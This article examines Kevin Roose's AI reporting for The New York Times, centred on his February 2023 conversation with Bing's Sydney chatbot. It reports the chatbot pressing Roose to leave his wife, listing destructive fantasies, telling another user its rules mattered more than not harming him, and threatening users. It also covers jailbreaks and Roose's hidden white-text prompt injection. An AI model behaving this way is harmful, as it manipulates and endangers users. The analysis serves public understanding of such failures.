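# Kevin Roose's AI reporting at The New York Times, 2022 to 2025

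## Kevin Roose and his column before the Bing conversation

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who wrote "The Shift", a technology column in The New York Times, from 2017 to 2026. From 2022 he wrote increasingly about artificial intelligence (AI), and his columns set off a public argument about how soon very capable AI will arrive and how close reporters should be to the companies building it. In June 2026, Roose announced in *Leaving The Times* that he would leave in August to start a media company with Casey Newton, his co-host on the Times podcast Hard Fork. His book *The AGI Chronicles* came out that October. NPR (2026) had scheduled the first episodes of Machine Gods, the pair's new podcast about AI, for the same month.

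Roose began at the Times in 2011, covering Wall Street banks. He left for New York magazine, then moved to the media company Fusion, and returned to the Times in June 2017. *Roose joining New York Times as biz columnist* (Roush, 2017) reproduced the staff memo, in which the business editor Ellen Pollock described his new job as a "reported column" on "the intersection of business, tech and power". In 2021 Roose published *Futureproof: 9 Rules for Humans in the Age of Automation*, which advised people whose work might be automated to cultivate the human skills that machines cannot replace.

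Roose and Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, first pitched the Times a programme on crypto, meme stocks and the metaverse, which the paper turned down. A slot opened when another host, Kara Swisher, left her podcast, and the first episode of Hard Fork went out on October 7, 2022. Editor & Publisher's launch notice, *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, lists AI-generated art as one topic alongside the metaverse and the future of social media. ChatGPT came out weeks later, and according to Roose, the hosts decided to cover AI almost exclusively. Over nearly four years they interviewed the heads of the three best-known AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models: Sam Altman of OpenAI twice, Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind three times. Roose therefore had a weekly reason to stay on speaking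 terms with people he wrote about.

A news reporter attributes claims to sources and keeps his opinion out of the story, but a columnist may write "I", describe how a product made him feel, and tell lawmakers what they ought to do. Roose did all three while working for the business desk, and he also interviewed people and tried the software himself. Readers can at least see where he stands. But they get his observations and his judgments together, often in the same sentence, and when he tests a chatbot alone there is no second observer to ask.

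### The newspaper's own interest

On December 27, 2023, the Times sued OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, for copyright infringement. Roose covered both companies. According to Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023), the Times alleged that they had used millions of its articles to train chatbots and had caused billions of dollars in damages, though it did not name a specific sum.

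OpenAI's defence is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September 2026. *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (AFP, 2026) reports that the department, in its filing, called training AI models on written works "exceedingly transformative". A Times spokesman, Graham James, replied that the government was backing "trillion-dollar AI companies" at the expense of American creators. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 both sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

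Roose's later columns disclose the Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The disclosure tells readers that the Times has an interest, but not whether it affected the writing. Roose's critics usually say he believes AI companies too readily, but a newspaper seeking damages from OpenAI has little motive to flatter it. The Times's interest also extends to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, because a ruling on fair use would help settle whether they must pay publishers. The suit cannot explain what Roose wrote in 2022, a year before the Times filed it.

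### Four terms

A *large language model* is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The review essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* traces the idea to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon had his wife Betty guess a passage from a detective story letter by letter. She got 69 percent right. Modern chatbots use the same principle with far more text and computing power.

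People disagree about what follows from that. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning. Altman joked in reply that he was a stochastic parrot too, and so was everybody else. His joke implied that describing how a model works does not by itself settle what it can do.

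*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. One common method is to have people mark a model's answers as good or bad and then adjust the model accordingly. Alignment methods are imperfect, as former OpenAI staff member Nisan Stiennon states in the title of *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026).

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) defined it as a general-purpose AI system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks a human ...". The Week's *The god in the machine* sets a wider test, almost anything a human can do, including driving. Roose's definition is easier to meet because it covers only cognitive tasks. In a 2022 column he used the term more loosely, for a machine capable of "thinking" for itself, and treated "human-level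 sentience" as what sceptics thought was far off. Sentience, the capacity to feel, differs from competence at tasks, and his later definition leaves it out.

When Roose wrote about the risks of AI in 2022, he mostly meant problems such as faked images, propaganda and lost jobs, rather than *existential risks*, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Neither of his two main AI columns that year mentions extinction.

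### August 2022: "How good A.I. is getting"

The first of those columns, *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (2022), appeared on August 24, three months before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI had invited Roose to test DALL-E 2, its program for turning written descriptions into pictures, and he had spent several days with it. He asked for a suburban house in the shape of a croissant and a sailboat knitted out of blue yarn, and got the pictures within seconds. He explained that the program uses a process called diffusion, which starts from random pixels and refines them until they match the description, and that the results are not collages of existing images.

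Roose began with pictures, then turned to other uses of AI. Five years earlier, the biggest AI story had been AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Roose now called that a party trick. Its descendant AlphaFold had predicted the structures of nearly all of the 200 million known proteins. People were using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to write screenplays and marketing emails, and more than a million programmers had signed up for GitHub's Copilot, which completes their code. Google had fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he claimed that its conversational model, LaMDA, was sentient. Roose set that claim aside but wrote that such models had become "eerily good" at humanlike conversation.

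This evidence varies in strength. AlphaFold's predictions are the strongest item, because biologists can check a predicted structure against a measured one. A million sign-ups for Copilot show interest but are little evidence of the code's quality. The weakest item is an anecdote about a book review that Roose used GPT-3 to write for the Times in 2021. He doubted that his editors would have suspected anything, but he had told them beforehand, so nobody tested his guess.

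Roose relied for his forecast on Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Cotra had estimated a 15 percent chance of "transformational A.I." by 2036. The term meant AI good enough to cause economic and social changes as large as the elimination of most white-collar knowledge jobs. By 2022 she had raised her estimate to 35 percent, citing the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3. Roose did not explain how she arrived at either number. He also wrote, without citing a survey, that fewer experts now felt sure of having years or decades to prepare. The only other person he quoted was Jack Clark, whom he introduced as a co-chair of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field. Roose did not mention that Clark was also a co-founder of Anthropic.

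Roose gave the sceptics one paragraph and named none of them. He reported their view that language models were "glorified parrots" and that true AGI was decades away, then argued that the dispute mattered less than it seemed. Even if the sceptics were right, he wrote, such programs could fill the internet with machine-made text and pictures, leave people unsure whom they were talking to, and give propagandists a cheap tool. That argument holds for these harms, since a forged photograph misleads people whether or not the program that made it understands anything. It does not apply to Cotra's forecast about jobs, because whether a program can take over most office work depends on how capable it is, which is what the sceptics disputed.

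He closed with requests to three groups. He wanted lawmakers and regulators to try the tools themselves, or at least read a book like Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Otherwise, he warned, Washington would repeat its post-2016 failure with social media, which he described as gridlock and testy hearings. He wanted companies to explain what they were building without playing down the risks, because they were developing the biggest models behind closed doors and testing them only with their own staff. If they refused, he wanted their engineers to go over their bosses' heads to policymakers and journalists, advice that could benefit reporters like him. He asked journalists, himself included, to stop invoking Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computers of film, and to stop illustrating stories about software with photographs of factory robots. He promised to write about AI "without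 resorting to hyperbole or Hollywood tropes".

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, answered the same day in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*. He agreed that breakthroughs were happening and that AI companies, unlike the promoters of the metaverse, had something to show for themselves. But he objected to technology journalists who, since DALL-E 2, seemed convinced that the future was about to arrive. Events soon supported Roose's view of the pace of progress.

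### December 2022: ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, and Roose reviewed it on December 5 in *The Brilliance and Weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022). He called it "quite simply, the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public". It could write working computer code, college-level essays and jokes, some of them funny, and it could guess at medical diagnoses. Roose cited OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that more than a million people had signed up in five days. He noted that the technology was not new. ChatGPT ran on an upgraded version of GPT-3, which dated from 2020, but anyone could now use such a model through a free web page. He made the same point to his colleague German Lopez in *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star*, saying that the benefits of AI had been "eternally five years away" and that a technology people had only heard about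 had now become real to them.

Roose spent a good part of the column on his reservations. He wrote that the model gives wrong answers even to simple math problems because it works by guessing which pieces of text belong together. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers after a flood of bad ones. The model had no information about events after 2021, so when Roose asked for a late-night comedy monologue, it produced dated jokes about Donald Trump leaving the Paris climate accord. OpenAI had set it to refuse improper requests, but users were already getting around the refusals by presenting requests as thought experiments or scenes from a play.

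He was too confident about that last problem. He wrote that future releases would "almost certainly close these loopholes", including ones that nobody had yet found, but gave no reason for thinking so. He also wrote that ChatGPT could remember what a user had told it, and that this might make personalised therapy bots possible. At the time, ChatGPT could draw only on the current conversation, and he did not discuss what might go wrong with such a therapist.

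Roose kept about half of the promise he had made in August. He described how the model works plainly and correctly, and the faults he listed were specific. Yet he opened the column with a joke about sucking up to "our new robot overlords" and later called the model a "linguistic superbrain". He wrote that ChatGPT might be the beginning of the end of white-collar work, or might be a "nifty tool" for students and customer service departments until something better replaced it, and he declined to choose between the two. OpenAI was rumoured to have a stronger model, GPT-4, on the way. He ended the column with "We are not ready", and put nearly the same words in the headline of his March 2025 column on AGI.

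By the start of 2023, Roose already believed that AI was improving faster than the public understood, that its makers said too little about the risks, and that the government was unprepared. The dangers he had written about were mainly people using the programs to do harm, the programs making mistakes, and office workers losing their jobs. Neither column mentions that a chatbot might unsettle the person talking to it, as Microsoft's Bing unsettled him that February.

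## The Bing conversation of February 2023

On the evening of February 14, 2023, Roose spent two hours typing to the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI and was available only to a small group of testers. A week earlier, Roose had written that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He took that back in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), which the Times published on February 16 along with the transcript. He now thought the chatbot was "not ready for human contact".

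Readers can check the column against the transcript, which contains 61 messages from Roose and 61 replies. The column leaves out several of Roose's important messages.

### The first hour

Roose began by asking for the chatbot's internal code name, which it said was confidential. When he guessed "Sydney", which other testers had already made public, it asked how he knew. It refused to show him its rules and said no when he asked whether it wished it could change any of them.

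In his fifteenth message, Roose introduced the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people repress. The chatbot summarised the idea from a web search and said it was "just a chat mode" with nothing to repress. Then it suggested that its shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules, which Roose had asked about earlier. He told it to "tap into that feeling" and be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot first warned that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", then wrote the lines that made the column famous, including "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive".

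Roose quoted those lines as what the chatbot would think if it had a shadow self, but he left out the warning. Near the top of the column, he also left out the condition, writing that Sydney "said it wanted to break the rules" and become a human. In the transcript, Sydney expressed the wish to be human in response to Roose's request that it stay in its shadow self and name who it would most like to be if rules did not matter.

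Next he asked what destructive act the shadow self might enjoy. A list appeared, then a stock message declining the topic replaced it. Roose asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical and that answering would break no rules. This time the list stayed on the screen, and it included wiping Bing's databases, hacking other websites and manipulating users into illegal acts. He asked for something "darker, and even more extreme", and a second list appeared and vanished. According to his note in the transcript, it included making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. A third answer, on how the chatbot would hack into computer systems, also disappeared. Readers therefore have only Roose's description of the most alarming material. He did tell them that the chatbot could only talk about such acts, not carry them out.

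Roose's column devotes half a sentence to the quarrel that followed the second deletion. The chatbot asked to change the subject, and Roose urged it, "as a friend", to keep going. It called him pushy and manipulative and told him to leave it alone. He apologised, and within two more messages they had agreed to be friends.

He then asked about the people who had built it. The chatbot named three, Alice, Bob and Carol. When he pressed for more, it added surnames (Smith, Jones and Lee) and a funny story about each. In one, Alice put salt instead of sugar in her husband's birthday cake. Roose objected that he could not find them on the companies' websites, and the chatbot replied that the names were aliases. It had almost certainly invented the three, since Alice, Bob and Carol are stock characters in cryptography textbooks. Roose played along, calling it unfair that they hid their names, asking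 how that felt, and suggesting they were scared that the chatbot would "become too powerful and betray them". The next reply repeated his phrase almost word for word. Roose's column does not mention the engineers, although they are the clearest sign in the transcript that the chatbot was making things up to suit the question.

### "Out of nowhere"

Roose wrote that the chatbot declared its love "out of nowhere", and the introduction to the transcript uses the same words, but the lines just before the declaration make that hard to accept. The chatbot had ended one reply by asking whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it. "i trust you and i like you!" he typed. The chatbot called him one of its favourite friends, added a kissing emoji, and offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He picked the secret, "something you've never told anyone". It built up suspense, he told it to go on,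 and it wrote that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him.

The chatbot's declaration of love followed an hour of confidences, a quarrel, a reconciliation and an exchange of trust. The phrase is fair in one respect, since Roose had not mentioned love or romance. He first responded by asking why it loved him and whether it declared its love to a lot of people. He then tried five times to change the subject, by asking about the chatbot's new job, requesting another topic, and bringing up movies, programming languages and a rake. The chatbot kept returning to love, and told him that he did not love his wife and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring.

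Near the end of the conversation, Roose asked the chatbot to return to search mode and help him buy a rake, and it produced several paragraphs of ordinary shopping advice. He wrote in his column that it "still wouldn't drop its previous quest". In the transcript, the chatbot made its last plea for love after it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else and he answered, "no, but i get the feeling you do."

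### Why the replies drifted

Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, went through the transcript line by line in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023). Improv actors follow a rule called "Yes, and", which means accepting whatever a partner has just made up and adding to it. A chatbot does something similar with text. At each turn, the model receives a document containing instructions the user cannot see, followed by every message so far from both sides. It predicts a reply, which is added to the document for the next turn.

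Microsoft gave the chatbot hidden instructions that named it Sydney and barred it from disclosing the name. The instructions also called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging", and described the rules as "confidential and permanent", words that also appear in the refusal Roose received. A model weighs such instructions against other text, so it doesn't always follow them. McGregor told ChatGPT never to write "two bits", then typed "Shave and a haircut", the first half of a well-known musical joke, and ChatGPT completed it.

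The instructions in Roose's conversation described a cheerful search assistant, but his messages called for a dark hidden self. A separate safety program added refusals. McGregor presumes that these refusals also entered the document, where they would have made further refusals more likely until newer messages outweighed them. He also thinks the conversation grew so long that the system began dropping parts of it.

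The transcript shows the same process on a small scale. The three questions about believing, trusting and liking first appear together just before the declaration, and then end nearly every reply, because a pattern already in the text makes its repetition more likely. The main exception is the reply giving advice on rakes, which was based on search results.

McGregor's account has limits, some of which he states. The published list of instructions came from the chatbot itself and may contain errors. He also claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online can explain every reply, but these categories are broad enough to cover almost any reply. He says little more about the love declaration than that such conversations are common on the internet. A better test would have been to rerun the conversation many times with one message changed, for instance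 without "i trust you and i like you!"

### The dispute over leading questions

Roose wrote that the chatbot, Sydney, "is not sentient", that such models guess at fitting answers, and that his questions might have set off the unhinged answers. He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem, and feared that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things. The conversation supports this fear only in part. The chatbot used false statements about his marriage to press him to leave his wife. He lost some sleep over the conversation, but the chatbot did not convince him of anything.

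The technology publication Pirate Wires accused Roose of misleading his readers. It argued that he had wanted a story about an evil robot and had asked for one until he got it: "Kevin is making scary faces in a mirror, and talking to himself." The transcript supports much of this, particularly in the exchanges about the shadow self and the engineers. Pirate Wires also complained that neither the transcript nor its introduction explained how the chatbot works, which is true, but the column published with them did. Pirate Wires' own explanation, that the chatbot was looking up answers about itself and summarising them ("googling itself"), was mostly wrong. The chatbot did sometimes search the web, as it did for Jung, but the model could write a love letter without looking anything up.

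Alignment researchers had a different complaint, about Microsoft. On February 15, the day before Roose's column, Evan Hubinger posted *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. The post collected screenshots from other users. In one, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the hidden rules, received the message "My rules are more important than not harming you". Hubinger could not be certain that every screenshot was real, but he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning looked. Fine-tuning is the extra training that turns a raw language model into a well-behaved assistant. Hubinger suggested that Bing might use a larger model than ChatGPT, and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models.

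The programmer Simon Willison recounted one example that is hard to blame on leading questions. A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing answered that the film was not out yet and would be released in December 2022, although it also gave the current date as February 12, 2023. In the argument that followed, it told the user, "You have not been a good user". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in Communications of the ACM that ChatGPT seldom behaved like this unless people used tricks, while Bing "went off the rails really fast". If chatbots only reflected their users, two built on similar technology should have behaved about the same.

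In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing it out without more training. Both fit Hubinger's suspicion, though they do not show whether the model's size or the rushed release was to blame.

Roose and Hubinger were therefore right that something had gone wrong, and Pirate Wires was right that Roose had helped cause it. A product that millions of people will use should not tell a married man to leave his wife, even after an hour of provocation. One conversation is enough to prove that Bing could do this, but not to establish how often it did, because Roose chose his questions to test its limits and tried them only once. The cause is also unclear, since the hidden instructions, the training, the length of the chat and Roose's own messages all influenced the replies together.

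### Other encounters with Sydney

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, spent two hours with the chatbot before Roose's column appeared. He called it "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". Like Roose, he used leading questions, asking whether von Hagen wanted to harm the chatbot and then how it would take revenge if it had no rules. It wrote several paragraphs, which the filter deleted. In a new session he asked it to imagine an opposite AI, which it named Venom, and to say what Venom would do to another student who had exposed its rules. Later he called the chatbot a girl and refused to apologise, and it wrote that he was not a good person and that it would block him.

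His account adds two observations to Roose's. When he copied prompts that other people had published, he never seemed to get the same results, so a transcript is a poor guide to what the next user will get. He also noticed that Sydney was likely to turn back into Bing whenever it ran a web search. He attributed this to the weight of the most recent answer, which would also explain the rake advice.

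An earlier case came from India. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Willison quotes another line from the complaint: "I am perfect and superior."

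Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. But Microsoft acknowledged that it had tested a chat feature named Sydney in India from late 2020, using earlier models. Gupta's complaint also predates any publicity about Sydney, so he cannot have been copying a famous case. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose in an interview that conversations like the one Roose had "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta's complaint weakens that defence because, even if Scott was right about the lab, a customer had described the problem on Microsoft's own website three months earlier.

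### Microsoft's response

In a February 15 post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model at times reflected the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would never run into this. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company had already updated the service several times.

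On February 17, the day after the column, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, a user had to clear the conversation and start again. The company said that about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages, a figure that doesn't show how many of those chats went wrong. Roose's chat had 122 messages. Under the new limit, it would have ended when he asked to see the rules, ten messages before he brought up Jung.

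The cut annoyed users, and Microsoft soon began to reverse it. It raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Central reported that by June 2023 the limits were 30 and 300. With a limit of 30 turns, Roose's conversation would have ended at "can we be friends?", 14 turns before the declaration. Microsoft had also changed how the chatbot answered. Mollman found that when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

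A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose called the column "probably the most consequential thing I'll ever write". He wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that other companies had stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality. The dates make it plausible that the column influenced Microsoft's limits on Bing, but the company was discussing the trouble with long chats before the column came out, and other users' screenshots were already circulating. His evidence for the effect on other companies was partly hearsay. The column certainly changed his own career. Anthropic invited him in later in 2023, and critics were still mocking the episode in 2025.

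### What chatbots later wrote about Roose

For months after the column, readers sent Roose screenshots of chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. He returned to the subject in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (August 2024). A user had asked Llama 3, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, how it felt about Kevin Roose. It produced a rant several paragraphs long that ended, Roose wrote, with "I hate Kevin Roose." He theorized that the models had absorbed the many articles about him and Sydney and had come to treat him as a threat.

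The first half of that theory is plausible. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that text a model memorises is "memorialized in the language model". A model trained on many accounts of a reporter and an angry chatbot can continue the story, without any grudge, when someone asks how it feels about the reporter. The question also invited an emotional answer, much as Roose's own questions had in 2023.

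Roose also tried to improve his reputation. He added flattering text about himself to his website, in white letters on a white background so that people would not see it, and some chatbots soon described him more warmly. They probably found the text by searching the web, since retraining a model takes far longer. A company could exploit the same weakness to promote its products. Simple Model's *Is AI Too Gullible to Trust?* quotes what Ali Farhadi, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose: "These models hallucinate, they can be manipulated, and it's hard to trust them."

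Researchers have since studied persona shifts like Sydney's under controlled conditions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in two small open models that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. Strengthening a pattern made the model show more of the trait, and measuring it let them detect a shift in persona. Microsoft mentioned no such measurement in 2023 and used the length of the chat as a rough substitute.

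In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested whether writing about badly behaved AI makes later AI behave worse. They trained several models from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often in tests. Extra text about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment did not involve Roose's column, which is a tiny share of any large model's training data, but it supports the idea behind his 2024 theory, that what people publish about chatbots can affect how later ones behave.

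## Reporting on Anthropic in 2023 and a teenager's death in 2024

After the Bing column, people with an interest in how a story was told began giving Roose access. In 2023 Anthropic invited him into its offices shortly before a product launch. In 2024 a mother who was about to sue a chatbot company talked to him about her son's death. Access reporting like this lets a reporter see things that outsiders cannot, but the source decides much of what he sees.

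### Inside Anthropic, July 2023

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. By mid-2023 it had 160 employees, a chatbot called Claude, and more than $1 billion from investors including Google and Salesforce. Roose spent weeks at the company, interviewing executives and engineers and sitting in on product meetings. He described the visit in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*, a column published on July 11, 2023, the day Anthropic released Claude 2. He wrote that Anthropic had invited him after his "scary run-in" with a chatbot, but did not say whether it had set any conditions.

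Roose had expected optimism but found dread. One employee told him that worry about AI often kept him awake. Another predicted over lunch that there was a 20 percent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade. Roose did not name the employee or give any reasoning behind the number. Ten uneventful years would not refute the prediction, since it implies an 80 percent chance of that outcome. The employee also did not speak for the whole company. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told Roose he was "actually not too concerned", and Roose came to think that many of Mann's colleagues were also hopeful underneath. They worried obsessively about alignment but believed they could solve it.

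Anthropic's contribution to alignment was a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles and instruct the model to follow them. A second model, rather than a person, then evaluates how well the first one follows them and corrects it. The 2023 list borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Roose admitted he had "no clue if it works". In his tests, Claude did about as well as ChatGPT and Google's Bard and seemed to have slightly stronger guardrails, but it lectured him whenever he tried to bait it.

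Roose learned more by tracing Anthropic's funding. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and they were among the first to treat AI as a threat to human survival. Many of Anthropic's early employees belonged to the movement, and much of its early funding came from rich people close to it, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried had invested more than $500 million in Anthropic before his crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz. An Open Philanthropy officer also sat on Anthropic's board. Amodei and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, both rejected the effective altruist label.

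These ties are also relevant to Roose's August 2022 column. A reader could easily have assumed that its two experts, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Jack Clark of Anthropic, were unconnected.

### Fear as marketing

Some sceptics, whom Roose did not name, suspected that AI labs were using fear as advertising, since people would want to try a chatbot powerful enough to end humanity. A leaked fund-raising document had shown Anthropic seeking up to $5 billion for a model that it said would be ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that if a developer truly believes language models carry existential risk, the only responsible course is to stop building more advanced ones.

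Dario Amodei gave Roose three replies, including that researchers cannot study the dangers of the strongest models without building them, and that if Anthropic never released anything, the public would be left with less safe products. Roose offered a comparison with Formula 1 racing and objected only mildly, noting that good models also make money. The argument makes a better case for research than for sales, because a company can study a model without selling it, and every release gives rivals something to beat.

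Amodei's technical argument was that the danger and its solution are often "coupled". Constitutional AI, for instance, needs a model that can interpret language well enough to detect when its own output breaks a rule. Roose did not assess this argument separately. The argument is fair for this one method, but it gives no reason to expect safety to improve as fast as the danger grows.

Finally, Amodei asked Roose to imagine that everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, leaving the work to people without such scruples. Roose said this might be true but found it less convincing than the other arguments. It reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a weapon can stop a bad guy with one, and it depended on Anthropic's motives surviving competition. Yet this reply addresses Liang's objection most directly, because it gives a reason stopping could make matters worse. Its success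 depends on whether a careful company makes its rivals more careful or just speeds up the race, and Amodei offered Roose no evidence on that.

Roose ended by calling Anthropic's anxiety "reassuring" and suggesting that the technology industry could use more of it. His reporting is evidence that the anxiety was real, but he had no way to find out whether anxious people build safer models.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, repeated the marketing charge in a 2026 guest essay for the Times, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. He argued that if the companies believe their own warnings, they must stop at once and lobby to make the others stop. If they don't believe them, he argued, they are frightening millions of people for gain, perhaps to make their products look powerful before they sell shares to the public. One of his examples was Claude Mythos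 Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic later released a version with guardrails, and Newport aired the "jaded" view that the original caution had been a publicity stunt.

Outside tests count against that view. The UK AI Security Institute recorded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that Mythos Preview had been the first model to break through its small test network. Newport also leaves out the possibility that people can be sincerely afraid and still profit from saying so. Roose had described both the fear and the benefit at Anthropic. The company had a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of misuse, which would be an expensive way to advertise. He also wrote that the company's concern with safety had improved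 its image and its executives' standing with lawmakers.

### Anthropic three years later

The commercial pressure that worried Roose and Liang has grown. By November 2026 Anthropic had filed to go public. In its amended S-1, a document US regulators require before a listing, the company said it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Such a warning is weak evidence of marketing, because investors can sue a company that hides risks from them.

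METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the safety claims that Roose could not judge. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low that July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. This weakens Amodei's case for building powerful models in order to make them safe, because three years later Anthropic still lacked strong evidence that its models were safe.

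Amodei has moved partway towards Liang's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. The proposal fixes a weakness in his 2023 thought experiment because a law would also bind people who ignore their consciences. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

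### Sewell Setzer III, October 2024

In 2023 Roose reported on Anthropic employees' fears about what future models might do to humanity. *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (October 2024) considered whether an existing chatbot might have harmed Sewell Setzer III, a ninth grader from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. Sewell had spent months on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and became deeply attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, was suing the company when Roose's article appeared.

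In 2022 Roose had written hopefully about personalised therapy bots, and earlier in 2024 he had made AI friends for a column and mostly enjoyed it. This time he interviewed Garcia and had a draft of her complaint, excerpts from Sewell's journal and logs of his chats. He also questioned the company and interviewed Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher who studies companion apps. She did not think the apps were inherently dangerous, but saw evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users. Much of his other evidence came from the plaintiff's side. Garcia is a lawyer, and Roose told readers that he met her during a media tour timed to the lawsuit.

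Roose cautioned that teenagers' mental health problems rarely have a single cause and that Sewell might not be typical of the app's young users. Sewell had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome, and in the months before his death a therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. After he started using the app, he withdrew from his family and his grades fell. The app may have harmed him, but a boy who is becoming depressed may also turn to a chatbot. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, was less cautious. In ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, he said he believed, though this can't be tested, that Sewell would be alive had he not been on Character.AI.

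Character.AI allowed users to rewrite a chatbot's replies, which can also steer the rest of the conversation. When Roose asked for comment, the company reviewed Sewell's account and said that someone, presumably Sewell, had edited some of the more sexual and graphic messages. Roose reported the edits and added that most of the messages were unedited. He also had similar conversations using his own account, including some about depression and self-harm, and saw no safety warning. These tests were his best evidence because they didn't depend on the family or the company. However, Character.AI had recently begun showing some users a crisis-line message, and Roose did not say whether he ran his tests before or after that change.

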